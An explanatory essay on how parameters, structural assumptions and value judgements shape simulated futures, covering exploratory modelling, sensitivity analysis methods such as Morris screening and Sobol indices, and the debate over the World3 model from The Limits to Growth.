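# How a model's settings and theoretical assumptions shape the futures it simulates

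## Simulated futures and the choices built into them

A simulation model of the future is a set of rules, nearly always written as a computer program, for calculating how certain quantities change over time. The modeller supplies the starting values, such as this year's population, output and pollution, and an equation for how fast each quantity changes. The computer uses the equations to calculate the values a short time later, then repeats the calculation from each new set of values until it reaches the last year of interest. Economists, climate scientists and military planners use such models because the quantities they study affect one another, and people are bad at following these chains of effects in their heads. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book from the policy research institute RAND, cite the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that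 a person's mental simulation usually holds no more than three variables and six steps.

Their own model, Wonderland, which they adapted from earlier work, is small by the standards of the field. For a rich region and a poor one, it calculates output per person, births and deaths, and the natural environment's capacity to support people. Growing population and wealth add to pollution. Innovation lowers the pollution from each unit of output, which the book calls decoupling. Once pollution passes a certain level, the environment's capacity starts to fall.

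Equations like these combine past data with assumptions about what causes what. The data stop at the present, so a projection for 2080 depends on the assumption that the same causes will keep working in the same way. Another competent modeller might have specified those causes differently.

### A model in one equation

Let A be some quantity that grows, an economy's output for instance. It starts at 1 and changes according to

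dA/dt = g·A^(1+k)

The left side is the speed at which A increases. On the right, g is a basic rate of growth, here 0.1 a year, and k sets how A's size affects its growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, g·A^k. If k is 0, that rate stays at 10% a year however large A gets, which is exponential growth. By the time A reaches 1,000, the rate has risen slowly to about 20% if k is 0.1, or fallen to about 5% if k is −0.1.

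A computer would typically calculate the growth in steps. With k at 0 and steps of one year, A goes from 1 to 1.1, then to 1.21, then to 1.331, and passes 1,000 in the 73rd year. Shorter steps bring the date forward because growth from the early months then compounds within the year. As the steps shrink toward zero, the time approaches its exact value of ln(1,000)/g, about 69 years. For any other k, the exact time is (1 − 1,000^(−k))/(g·k), or about 50 years at k = 0.1 and about 100 years at k = −0.1. Changing this one exponent by 0.1 therefore moves the date about 19 years earlier or 30 years later. The long-run character of the growth also changes as k passes zero.

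### What can differ between two runs

A run is one simulated future, produced by one full set of choices. Those choices include parameters, the numbers in a model's equations that the modeller sets and can change between runs. In the equation above, halving g to 0.05 doubles the wait at k = 0 to 138 years. Wonderland has 43 parameters, including the rates of economic growth and of decoupling.

Runs can also have different starting values. If A starts at 2 instead of 1, it reaches 1,000 after 62 years instead of 69. Some starting values, such as the present population, can be measured, but others are guesswork. *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) gives the example of combat models, whose users cannot predict what circumstance would set off a third world war.

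A structural choice is a theoretical judgement about which variables a model contains and what form its equations take. Many energy models, for example, calculate the cheapest way for a whole country to meet its energy demand, as though one planner with complete knowledge made every purchase. DeCarolis, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) point out in *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* that when such a model has linear equations, the cheapest technology tends to take the entire market. Other models simulate households' own choices, so drivers' worries about range or charging points affect the projected number of electric cars. The two types of model can start from identical prices and project very different numbers of electric cars. To restrain the cost-minimising type, modellers often cap how fast a technology can spread, though DeCarolis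 and colleagues note that such caps lack a strong empirical basis.

Deciding which simulated futures are good requires value judgements. In 121 simulated futures with different rates of growth and decoupling, Lempert and colleagues tested a policy that raises the rate of decoupling by one percentage point. They scored the policy by its regret, the gap between its performance in a given future and that of the best available policy there. On a measure that counted only income and length of life in rich countries, the policy had at most mild regret in almost every future. They then scored the same futures on a measure that covered the whole world and gave weight to the environment, and the regret became overwhelming wherever economic growth outpaced decoupling. Values can also affect what happens within a simulation. Wonderland includes future decision-makers who respond to environmental damage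 once they notice it, and one of the model's settings is the weight they give to growth relative to nature.

The remaining source of difference is chance. Suppose that in the small model, with k at 0, the computer tosses a coin each year and sets g at 0.05 for heads and 0.15 for tails. The average is still 0.1, but two runs with identical settings will now diverge. After 69 years, about two-thirds of runs will have A between 700 and 1,400, and the rest will fall outside that range. To distinguish the effect of changing a setting from the effect of chance, a modeller has to repeat each run many times.

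### Where a parameter ends and a theory begins

The small model has two parameters, g and k, but most people would write it with only g. The textbook equation for growth, dA/dt = g·A, implicitly sets k to 0. Someone who started from it could vary g over its whole defensible range and publish the spread of dates without finding out that the dates also depend on k. Setting k to 0 assumes that growth is exponential, a theoretical judgement that people can reasonably dispute. It implies that the percentage growth rate neither rises because growth feeds on its own results nor falls as the easy gains run out. Lempert and colleagues list exponential growth first among four assumptions that give World3, the model behind the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*, its strong tendency to end in collapse.

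So the line between a parameter and a structural choice depends partly on how somebody happened to write the model. Maier, Guillaume and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty, sensitivity and scenario analysis*, suggest that analysts can treat alternative structures, and alternative goals for an optimisation model, as inputs. A program can then switch between theories much as it switches between numbers. This helps only with theories that somebody has thought of and coded. For example, no value of k makes A level off. That takes a new term, such as an extra factor of (1 − A/500) on the right-hand side. With that factor, A never reaches 1,000, whatever the values of g and k.

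### Ensembles and kinds of outcome

An ensemble is a collection of runs with different settings, and producing one is largely mechanical. In International Futures, a global model at the University of Denver, the user picks a parameter, its lowest and highest values, and the size of the steps between them. According to *Sensitivity Run*, the Pardee Center's help page for the model, at each step the software copies the new value into the model's working file, recalculates every variable, and stores the requested outputs year by year.

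Combining three values of g with three of k gives a very small ensemble of nine runs. The table shows how many years A takes to reach 1,000.

| | k = −0.1 | k = 0 | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.05 | 199 | 138 | 100 |
| g = 0.10 | 100 | 69 | 50 |
| g = 0.15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |

To turn numbers like these into a claim about the future, the analyst sorts the runs into kinds of outcome, which are classes of runs that share a stated feature, such as collapse or warming below 2 °C. The analyst has to choose the feature. In *Towards an Analytical Framework for Experimental Design in Exploratory Modeling*, Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan (2018) found no specific technique in the literature for choosing which outcomes to look at, because so much depends on the purpose of the analysis. If the feature is that A reaches 1,000 within 75 years, five of the nine runs have it. The share of runs, which is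 the fraction of an ensemble that shows a given kind of outcome, is then 56%.

That share of runs, 56%, is not by itself a probability. If the analyst moves the cut-off to 60 years, the share falls to three in nine. If the analyst keeps 75 years and adds a row for g = 0.2, where all three runs are fast, it rises to eight in twelve. The second change is more troubling because the question stayed the same and nobody learned anything about the world. Maier and colleagues make the same distinction between methods that start from probability distributions for the inputs, and so can give probabilities for the outputs, and sets of scenarios, which cannot.

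Ensembles of real models are far larger and still cover only a small part of what is possible. Testing every combination of just two values for each of Wonderland's 43 parameters would take 2^43 runs, nearly nine trillion. Analysts sample instead, and the charts they publish are slices through the sample, which can mislead. One chart in the RAND book places two named scenarios, "Conventional World" and "Barbarization", by their rates of economic growth and decoupling. Both grow at 1.8% a year, with decoupling rates of 1.5% and 1% respectively. The scenarios also differ in how growth divides between rich and poor regions, how severe the environmental limits are, and what future decision-makers care about. The chart shows none of these differences, so a reader could easily conclude that half a percentage point of cleaner technology is all that separates the two futures. To avoid that mistake,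 analysts need either sensitivity indices, which divide the variation in an output among the settings, or a systematic search of the ensemble for the combinations of settings behind an outcome.

An ensemble can include too many futures as well as too few. Lempert and colleagues observe that a completely diverse ensemble would include every future anyone could represent, and so would support no useful argument. They narrowed Wonderland's settings by requiring the model to reproduce past trends and a range of existing forecasts. How much researchers can learn from an ensemble depends heavily on such constraints, which come from outside the model.

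### Where the practice comes from

Analysts have long rerun models with altered numbers to check a forecast. The idea that the reruns might be the main result goes back to work at RAND for the US Army, in a project on how much intelligence and electronic warfare contribute to the outcome of a battle. Bankes asked why some computer models succeed so well while others fail. Programs that simulate nuclear explosions work, despite their great size and relatively primitive tools, because physicists can check their predictions by experiment. Nobody can repeat a world war to check a combat model. Without that check, Bankes argued, modellers tend to judge quality by completeness and keep adding detail. He tells a mock history of a combat simulation that grows to several million lines of code and hundreds of thousands of inputs until it becomes unmanageable, and modellers start on its successor.

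The next year, Bankes's article *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) used the term consolidative modelling for the usual practice, in which the modeller gathers known facts into a single package and uses it as a stand-in for the real system. Exploratory modelling is for cases where the known facts are insufficient. The modeller guesses the missing details, runs the model to see how the world would behave if the guesses were right, then changes the guesses and runs it again. Each run is an experiment on the model rather than a prediction, and it provides one step in an argument, of the form "if we assume X, then Y follows". Bankes had already compared the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through an argument but gives them no reason to believe its conclusion.

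*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* turned this into a method for long-term policy. Lempert and colleagues ask which actions today would serve long-term interests, rather than what the future will bring, and look for policies that do reasonably well across a large ensemble. Moallemi and colleagues characterise the wider school as declining to rely, under uncertainty, on a single structure, a single set of parameters or a single definition of what is desirable.

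The RAND book seems to claim too much for the method when it argues that a diverse enough ensemble will most likely contain a useful approximation of the future that actually arrives, so that a conclusion true of every run will also be true of that future. Nobody can check beforehand whether an ensemble is diverse enough. The book also says, in its discussion of World3, that a model's structure determines which futures it can represent. Running the model more times therefore cannot produce a future that its structure rules out.

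Varying a model's settings therefore raises two separate questions. The first is which settings produce which kinds of outcome, and enough careful runs of the model can go a long way towards answering it. The second is what those results show about an argument made with the model's help, such as the argument that growth must end in collapse. That depends on whether a well-informed person could defend the settings that would overturn the conclusion, which has to be judged on evidence from outside the model.

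## Measuring how much each setting matters

Sensitivity analysis examines how much each input to a model, meaning anything the analyst varies between runs, contributes to the spread in its results. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, distinguish it from uncertainty analysis, which measures how wide the spread is without attributing it to particular inputs. *The future of sensitivity analysis*, a position paper, lists uses that include deciding which data to collect next and finding inputs that later work can safely hold fixed. The methods differ mainly in how much of the space of possible settings they cover, and two methods can give opposite answers about the same model.

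### Sensitivity at one point

Local sensitivity is the derivative of the output with respect to one input, taken at a single combination of settings. In the growth equation of the previous section, A takes about 69 years to grow from 1 to 1,000 when g is 0.1 and k is 0. The derivative of this time with respect to k is about −239 years per unit of k, so raising k by 0.1 should shorten it by 24 years, and lowering k by 0.1 should lengthen it by 24. Raising k actually shortens it by 19 years and lowering k lengthens it by 30, because the growth time is not linear in k.

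Economists often prefer the elasticity, the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input, because it has no units. The elasticity of the wait with respect to g is −1 everywhere. The elasticity with respect to k is zero at the central setting, even though k can change the wait by decades. This is because k is zero there, and 1% of zero is zero.

One-at-a-time analysis tests each input separately. The analyst chooses a low, a central and a high value for each input and runs the model once with every input at its central value. The analyst then runs the model with one input at its low value and again with it at its high value, keeping the others at their central values, and repeats this for each input. With n inputs this takes 2n + 1 runs. The analyst ranks the inputs by how far each one moved the output, often in a tornado diagram, a bar chart with the widest bar at the top.

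In the table of nine growth runs, this method uses only the middle row and the middle column. Varying g changes the wait from 138 years to 46, and varying k changes it from 100 to 50, so g ranks first. The method leaves out the four corner runs, so an analyst who used it to state the overall uncertainty would report a range of 46 to 138 years, when the full table runs from 33 to 199.

### What the corners contain

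The omission can be much worse than that. Take the model y = x1 + x2·x3, where each input can lie anywhere from −1 to 1. From the midpoint, where all three are 0, moving x1 takes y from −1 to 1. Moving only x2 or only x3 leaves y at 0, because the other is 0 and so their product is too. The analyst concludes that only x1 matters and that y stays between −1 and 1. But y is 2 when all three inputs are 1, and −2 when x1 and x3 are −1 and x2 is 1. The effect of x2 depends on the value of x3, which statisticians call an interaction, and the analyst varied x2 only while x3 was 0, the one value at which x2 has no effect.

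Saltelli and colleagues add a geometric objection. The possible settings of three inputs can be pictured as a cube. An analyst who changes one input at a time from the centre can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. Every point on these paths lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and that ball fills about half the cube. With ten inputs, the ball fills about 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube. The analyst explores even less than this, because the points lie only on lines through the centre and miss nearly all of the ball.

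The percentage alone proves less than it seems to, because any finite set of runs fills none of the cube's volume. Where the runs are matters more. In the ten-dimensional cube, a one-at-a-time run is never more than 0.5 from the centre, while a randomly chosen point is typically about 0.9 from it. The analysis therefore never includes a future in which several settings are unusual together. This does no harm if the settings' effects add up, because the runs on the cross are then enough to calculate the results in the corners. However, more runs on the same cross cannot show whether the effects add up.

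The same objection applies outside computer modelling. Fine-tuning arguments in cosmology hold that life would be impossible if the constants of physics were slightly different, and *The Beginning and the End* (2013) includes the criticism that they typically vary only one of 31 constants at a time. With 31 inputs, the ball fills less than a hundred-trillionth of the cube. Such an argument can show that changing one constant alone would rule out life, but not whether changes to several constants might offset one another.

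### Morris screening

One remedy that takes relatively few model runs is to repeat the one-at-a-time steps from many different points, as the statistician Max Morris proposed in 1991. The analyst puts all the inputs on a common scale, picks a random combination of settings and runs the model. The analyst then moves one input by a fixed step and runs the model again. The change in the output divided by the size of the step is that input's elementary effect at that point. The analyst moves the next input from the new position, and continues until each input has moved once. This sequence is called a trajectory and takes n + 1 runs for n inputs. After r trajectories from different random starts, every input has r elementary effects.

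Positive and negative elementary effects can cancel in their plain average, μ, so analysts usually rank the inputs by μ*, the average size of the effects regardless of sign. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much an input's effect varies between starting points. In the three-input example, the elementary effect of x1 is always 1, so its σ is 0. The elementary effect of x2 equals the value of x3. If the starting points are spread evenly over the input ranges, x2 has a μ close to 0 but a μ* of about 0.5 and a σ of about 0.58, so the screening finds the influence that one-at-a-time analysis missed. Analysts cannot tell from a high σ whether the cause is an interaction between inputs or a curved response to the input itself.

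Barnes, Tehranchi and colleagues (2026) chose Morris screening in *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* because their energy model had 342 uncertain inputs. With that many inputs, ten trajectories take 3,430 runs. They also multiplied each elementary effect by the input's standard deviation and divided it by the output's. Without such scaling, a ranking can change when the analyst switches from dollars to cents.

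### Dividing up the variance

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the settings together over their whole ranges and divides the variation in the output among them. Its best-known tools are two indices associated with the mathematician Ilya Sobol, both based on the variance, which is the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Calculating the variance requires a probability distribution for each setting. Analysts commonly treat every value in the range as equally likely, though the range alone may not justify that assumption.

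Across the nine growth runs in the table, the average wait is 89 years and the variance is about 2,460. Averaging each row gives 146, 73 and 48 years for the three values of g. This removes the effect of k, so these averages differ only because of g. Their variance is about 1,710, or 69% of the total, which is the first-order index of g. The column averages of 122, 84 and 61 years give k a first-order index of 25%. The remaining 5% or so is interaction, because k changes the wait more when growth is slow.

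The general formula for the first-order index is

S_i = V[E(y | x_i)] / V(y)

where V stands for variance and E for an average. Working from the inside out, the analyst fixes x_i at some value, averages y over all the other inputs, repeats this for every value of x_i, and calculates the variance of the averages as a fraction of the total. As Saltelli and colleagues put it in words, S_i is the fraction by which the variance of y would be expected to fall if one could fix x_i, provided the inputs are independent of one another.

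The total index is

T_i = E[V(y | x_~i)] / V(y)

where x_~i stands for all the inputs except x_i. Here the analyst fixes everything else, measures how much y still varies as x_i moves, and averages that variance over all settings of the other inputs. The result includes the effect of x_i alone and every interaction it takes part in. In the growth table, the total index is about 75% for g and 31% for k. They add up to more than 100% because the interaction between g and k counts towards both.

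Fully dividing the variance would give each interaction its own term. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), who describe the *sensobol* software package for these calculations, count 1,023 terms for a model with ten inputs. The total index condenses them into one number per input.

In the three-input example, each input is spread evenly from −1 to 1 and so has a variance of 1/3. x1 therefore contributes 1/3 to the variance of y, and the product x2·x3 contributes 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, for a total of 4/9. The first-order index of x1 is (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. For x2 it is 0, because the product averages to zero over the range of x3 whatever the value of x2. The total index of x2 is based on the variance that remains when x1 and x3 are fixed, which is x3²/3. Since x3² averages 1/3, the average remaining variance is 1/9, or 1/4 of the total. By symmetry, x3 has the same indices as x2.

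| Input | Change in y, one at a time from the midpoint | Morris μ* | Morris σ | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0 | 1/4 |

An analyst who varies all the inputs together can therefore still miss the effects of x2 and x3 by looking only at first-order indices, which are also zero for both. According to Puy and colleagues, the first-order index helps to decide which input to research first, because it measures the expected gain from learning that input alone. Dropping an input from the analysis is justified only if its total index is close to zero.

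### The sampling behind the indices

For larger models, analysts estimate the indices from a sample. The usual procedure, which Puy and colleagues set out in detail, goes as follows.

1. Draw two independent tables of settings, A and B. Each has N rows, one per run, and n columns, one per input.
2. For each input i, make a hybrid table, AB_i, by copying A and replacing only column i with the same column from B.
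3. Run the model on every row of A, B and all the hybrids.
4. Compare the results row by row.

Matching rows of A and AB_i differ only in x_i. Half the average squared difference between their outputs, divided by V(y), estimates the total index:

T_i ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A) − f(AB_i)]² / V(y)

Here f stands for the model's output, and the sum runs over the N rows. For the first-order index, the comparison is with B, whose rows have only x_i in common with those of AB_i:

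S_i ≈ (1/N) Σ f(B)·[f(AB_i) − f(A)] / V(y)

If x_i matters by itself, outputs from matching rows of B and AB_i tend to be high or low together. Subtracting f(A), which shares no setting with B, removes the part of the product unrelated to x_i.

The calculation takes N(n + 2) runs, where n is the number of inputs and N is the sample size. According to *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), a tutorial, N can be a few thousand. Even with N at 1,000, the 43 parameters of Wonderland would take 45,000 runs, which is easy for a small model but infeasible for one that needs a day per run. Calculating separate indices for every pair of inputs takes N(2n + 2) runs, as in *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022). If the model includes randomness, it needs still more runs. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally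 persistent pathogens* (2026), for example, averages several runs at every combination of settings.

When a model is too slow for this, analysts can fit an emulator, a statistical approximation of the model, to a few hundred runs and use it to predict the output at other settings almost instantly. They then calculate the indices from the emulator, so the accuracy of the indices depends on how well it predicts the model's output.

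Puy and colleagues caution that variance may be a poor measure of uncertainty when results are very lopsided or fall into separate clusters, as they do when some runs collapse and others flourish. The textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* includes the related criticism that the standard methods measure changes in a number, while users of these models often care about a change from one regime to another. An analyst can partly address this by scoring each run 1 if it collapses and 0 if not, then dividing the variance of that score among the inputs. This shows which inputs affect whether collapse happens, but not the value at which it begins.

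### What published studies do

Saltelli and colleagues searched for journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty in their titles, abstracts or keywords. From about 6,000 results they took the twenty most-cited papers in each of 19 subject areas, with some papers appearing in several areas. They read 324 papers and discarded 44, which either contained no relevant analysis or varied only one input. Of the remaining 280, 41% used a global method and 34% moved one input at a time. In the other 25%, the method was unclear or there was no sensitivity analysis. Only 7% of the papers used a clearly linear model, while 61% used a clearly nonlinear one.

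The fields that produce many long-range projections did rather badly. In economics and finance, eight of 18 papers varied one input at a time and five used global methods. In energy, 15 of 36 papers varied one input at a time and 14 used global methods.

The review gives inconsistent figures for the share of papers that fail to explore the inputs properly. The abstract gives 42%, while the conclusion gives "up to 65%", or a little over 20% if every model of unclear form is in fact linear. The lowest figure is the strongest evidence of actual error because it covers only papers that applied one-at-a-time analysis to plainly nonlinear models. Even for those papers, "false" in the review's title seems too strong, since the analyses may have ranked the inputs correctly, though readers had no way to tell. Ordinary practice was probably worse than in the sample, which consisted of highly cited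 papers that explicitly addressed the subject.

### How ranges, outputs and dates change the ranking

The results of even a well-run global analysis depend on the ranges chosen for the settings. Suppose the three values of k in the growth table were −0.2, 0 and 0.2 instead of −0.1, 0 and 0.1. With the same equation and the same values of g, the first-order index of k would rise from 25% to 52% and that of g would fall from 69% to 37%, reversing their ranking.

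How much a setting matters depends just as much on the output and the time span. With g at 0.1, varying k across its original range changes the time A takes to double only from 7.2 years to 6.7. An analyst interested in the next decade could reasonably ignore k, but one asking when A will grow a thousandfold would need to account for it.

Earlier studies of energy models had found that demand, fuel costs, discount rates and technology costs mattered most. In their study of US energy costs and emissions in 2030, Barnes and colleagues also found that a few inputs account for most of the variation in results, but theirs were mainly the prices at which states trade energy with their neighbours, assumptions about methane, and policies. They think the difference is probably due to the outputs they chose and their short horizon. People can predict the cost of a wind turbine fairly well five years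 ahead, but not thirty, so a study that ends in 2030 gives technology costs a narrow range, which lowers their ranking.

Their own results depend on which emissions they count. When they counted only carbon dioxide, the limit on how fast electric cars could spread was among the five most influential inputs in 18 of the 48 states. When they added methane, the top input in 38 states was methane's global warming potential, the factor that converts a tonne of methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. That factor is 27 to 30 for warming over a century and 81 to 83 for warming over twenty years. Much of the apparent uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of time period, which better measurements of pipeline leaks would not settle.

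Barnes and colleagues also sampled state requirements for renewable electricity from 0 to 100% of each state's 2030 target, because policy was changing so fast. In California, Maine, Massachusetts and New York, these requirements influenced energy costs more than fuel prices did. They acknowledge that this is partly because the range was so wide. An analyst who expected the states to keep their targets would have used a much narrower range, and might have concluded that the requirements had little effect on costs.

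Ranges are hardest to choose when there is little evidence, and modellers handle this in opposite ways. Where Barnes and colleagues could find no range for an input, they assumed a uniform deviation such as 5% either way, which tends to rank little-studied inputs low. Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025), in *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, instead gave a deliberately wide range to cannibalisation, the fall in the value of solar or wind power as its share of the market grows. They had found little research on it outside Europe and the United States. It came out as the main influence on how much solar and wind capacity the world builds. They reached similar conclusions with a narrower range, which makes the result more credible.

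Burton and colleagues used a model of electricity generation in 71 regions. They varied 30 inputs, half of them policies, and fitted emulators to 500 runs. They then varied the emulators' inputs one at a time, repeating this from several fixed points to approximate the effect of varying inputs jointly. The relative importance of the non-policy inputs changed when all policies went from baseline to maximum strength. Their other results suggest why. High cannibalisation raised median power-sector emissions in 2050 by 3.6 to 4.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year under baseline policies, depending on how long projects take to build, but by only 0.6 to 2.3 billion under moderately strong policies.

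Repeating the analysis in this way improved on using a single centre, but it covers only the combinations somebody thought to try. Burton and colleagues drew 20,000 samples from their emulators for each policy scenario, so computing time can hardly have prevented a full variance-based analysis. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) recommends treating the scenario as one more input within a single analysis, and Burton and colleagues' emulators already included policy as an input.

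How an analyst groups the inputs also matters. Burton and colleagues varied cannibalisation worldwide at once but varied policies region by region, which they note biases the comparison against policy.

Saltelli and colleagues describe modellers who adjust the parameter ranges until the results look acceptable. They also note that in disputes over regulation, companies tend to exaggerate uncertainty while regulators play it down. Publishing the parameter ranking under more than one set of ranges is a partial safeguard. *Modelling the Role of Nitric Oxide in Cerebral Autoregulation* (2015) does this, using absolute bounds for the parameters in one analysis and relative bounds in another.

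### When a simple method is enough

One-at-a-time analysis is still used despite criticism, partly because it requires few model runs. A model with 30 inputs needs 61 runs, compared with 32,000 for variance-based indices with N at 1,000. The results are also easy to interpret. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) lists among the method's advantages that when only one input changes, any change in the output must come from that input. Another advantage is that the runs start from settings at which the model is known to work, so fewer of them crash. Saltelli and colleagues counter that crashes at unfamiliar settings expose programming errors that the modeller needs to know about.

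The economist Edward Leamer suggested that people rarely use global methods because "their honesty seems destructive". An analysis that lets every input vary may show a range of outcomes too wide to support any recommendation, which gives some people a reason to avoid it.

The simple method is enough when the output is a linear function of the inputs, because a given change to an input then has the same effect whatever the input values are. A model built from linear equations can still produce nonlinear output. The energy model that Barnes and colleagues used minimises cost subject to linear equations, yet its energy prices stayed stable under moderate renewable requirements and rose sharply under strict ones.

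A few extra runs can reveal interactions between inputs. In the growth table, lowering g to 0.05 adds 69 years to the wait and lowering k to −0.1 adds about 31, so if the effects were additive, doing both would give 169 years, but the actual figure is 199. In the three-input example, adding the separate effects gives y = 1 when every input is 1, but the actual value is 2. A mismatch at one combination of settings shows that the inputs interact, although agreement there would not prove that they never do.

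One-at-a-time analysis is also enough to show that an input matters. If changing one defensible setting turns growth into collapse, the model is sensitive to that setting, whatever a larger sample shows. The method is unreliable for ruling out an input, because one that has no effect at the central settings may determine the outcome at other settings.

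## When the theory changes: world models and climate-economy models

A sensitivity analysis varies the numbers in a model but normally keeps its equations fixed, so it cannot show what a different theory would produce. The best-documented dispute over this concerns two world models of the early 1970s, in which economic growth ended in collapse. Critics changed a few equations and got very different futures.

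Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had simulated companies and cities with a method he called system dynamics, which describes a system through its feedback loops. In June 1970 he attended a meeting of the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the world's long-term problems. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* recounts that he sketched a model of the world economy and ecosystem on the flight home. This model became World2. A team under his colleague Dennis Meadows extended it into World3 and presented the results in the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* in March 1972. That book caused an international row, whereas Forrester's own earlier book had reached few readers. The two books had the same essential structure and conclusions, as Hecox (1976) points out in *Limits to Growth Revisited*.

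### The loops that produce collapse

A reinforcing feedback loop makes a growing quantity grow faster, and the two most important in World3 drive population and industrial capital (factories and machines). More people have more children, and more capital produces more output, some of which goes into building further capital. Balancing loops counter this growth through pollution, hunger and the depletion of minerals and fuels, which raise the death rate or divert investment as population and industry grow.

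In World3, the balancing loops act too late to bring growth to a gentle stop. Pollution takes time to do harm, and families take a generation or two to adjust their size to a higher income. Population and capital therefore overshoot the level that the environment can sustain, which damages the environment and lowers that level.

The standard run assumes no major change in human values or in how the world economy works. In 1970, the simulated world has enough resources to last 250 years at that year's rate of use, but industry keeps growing and uses them up much sooner. As the best deposits run out, extraction takes a rising share of capital and leaves less to invest. Eventually investment no longer covers wear and tear, and industry shrinks. Agriculture and medicine shrink too, because they depend on industry for fertilisers, fuel and equipment. Population keeps rising for a while because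 so many people are young, then falls as the death rate climbs.

The authors then reran the model with various changes.

| What the authors changed | What happened in the run |
|---|---|
| Twice the stock of resources | Pollution stops growth, and collapse follows |
| Twice the stock, and a quarter of the new material per unit of output from 1975 | Pollution again stops growth; population falls more suddenly and further |
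| Births equal to deaths from 1975 | Income rises fast until resources run short |
| Births equal to deaths, and no growth of capital after 1985 | A high standard of living, which eventually decays as resources run short |
| Births equal to deaths, no growth of capital after 1990, and six further policies on resources, pollution, food and durable goods | A stable population and economy |

Doubling the resources achieves so little because resource use grows exponentially. If use grows at 4% a year, a supply that would last 250 years at the initial rate of use lasts only ln(1 + 0.04 × 250)/0.04, or about 60 years. A 500-year supply lasts 76 years. Cutting the material needed for each unit of output to a quarter turns that 500-year supply into a 2,000-year one, which lasts 110 years. In the model, pollution halts growth before resource shortages can.

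*The Limits to Growth* argued that the arrangement of a model's feedback loops matters far more than the numbers in them. On this view, different numbers would change the date of a collapse but not whether it happens. The modellers therefore felt able to proceed with very poor data. For example, they had almost no global figures for the effect of pollution on length of life. They tried several curves, found that the model's overall behaviour hardly changed, and kept one in which a tenfold rise in pollution does almost nothing and a hundredfold rise does great harm. This test varied one assumption at a time, so it could not rule out that the choice of curve has a large effect when other settings are different.

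*The Limits to Growth* includes a table of runs that supports, perhaps unintentionally, the claim that the collapse depends on the model's structure. Changing the assumptions about resources and recycling altered the numbers, but the collapse still occurred. To stabilise population, the modellers had to add a causal link that sets births equal to deaths, and in later runs they added a similar link between investment and depreciation. They avoided collapse by changing the model's structure, and their critics could do the same with other equations.

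### The optimists' equations

Forrester had challenged those who believed in a different model to set it out in the same explicit detail. Robert Boyd did so in *World Dynamics: A Note*, published in *Science* in August 1972. He added a single variable for technology to World2. World3 has no such variable because, as *The Limits to Growth* explains, a contraceptive pill and an oil rig affect different parts of the system. As technology accumulates in Boyd's version, the world gets more food, and it uses fewer resources and emits less pollution per unit of output. He also changed the equation for births so that they fall further as people grow richer. The modified model produced no collapse, and population levelled off while the quality of life rose.

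Boyd wrote a technological optimist's beliefs into the equations and got an optimistic future, much as Forrester had got a pessimistic one from pessimistic beliefs. Boyd did not offer his result as a better forecast. If each side's assumptions produce the future that side expects, the model's results cannot show which side is right.

A larger critique followed in Cole's *Models of doom* (1973), by a group at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit. The group reran the model with discovery and recycling adding to usable resources each year, and with pollution control also improving each year. Annual improvements of roughly 1 or 2% were enough to postpone collapse indefinitely.

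This looks like the recycling run in *The Limits to Growth*, but the mathematics is different. A one-time improvement, however large, delays depletion by a fixed time, while continuing improvement can prevent it. Suppose output grows 4% a year and the material needed per unit of output falls 5% a year. Total use then shrinks by about 1% a year, and all future use adds up to about 100 years' worth at today's rate, so a stock that would last 250 years at that rate never runs out. The Sussex group could manage with lower rates of improvement probably because World3 assumes that resource use per person levels off at high incomes, so that total use eventually grows little faster than population.

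Whether technology keeps improving is therefore a critical assumption, meaning that changing it within a defensible range reverses the conclusion. Neither side could defend its choice by running the model again. A reply from the *Limits* team in the same volume attributed much of the disagreement to two views of humanity's place in nature. *The Limits to Growth* had already called technological optimism the most common and most dangerous reaction to its findings. It asked what side effects each new technology would have, how long society would take to adopt it, and which limit growth would meet next. These are fair questions about the Sussex reruns, which assume that technology improves every year at no cost. The 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, included technologies that improve in response to shortages, after a delay and at a cost in capital. This was a better answer than the first reply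 because it put the disputed theory into equations that others could inspect.

Other critics objected to how World3 treats population. Hecox reports their points that birth rates were already falling in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate data, and that World3 ties births so closely to economic conditions that a vigorous family planning programme in a poor country cannot succeed in the model. He adds that falling birth rates alone would not remove the threat of collapse, since population would still grow a great deal before levelling off.

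### Ten per cent on three parameters

In a separate 1976 study, Vermeulen and de Jongh challenged the claim that numbers do not matter. According to *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019), they changed World3's parameters one at a time to find the most sensitive, then changed several together. Changing just three parameters by 10% each, starting in 1975, prevented the simulated population collapse.

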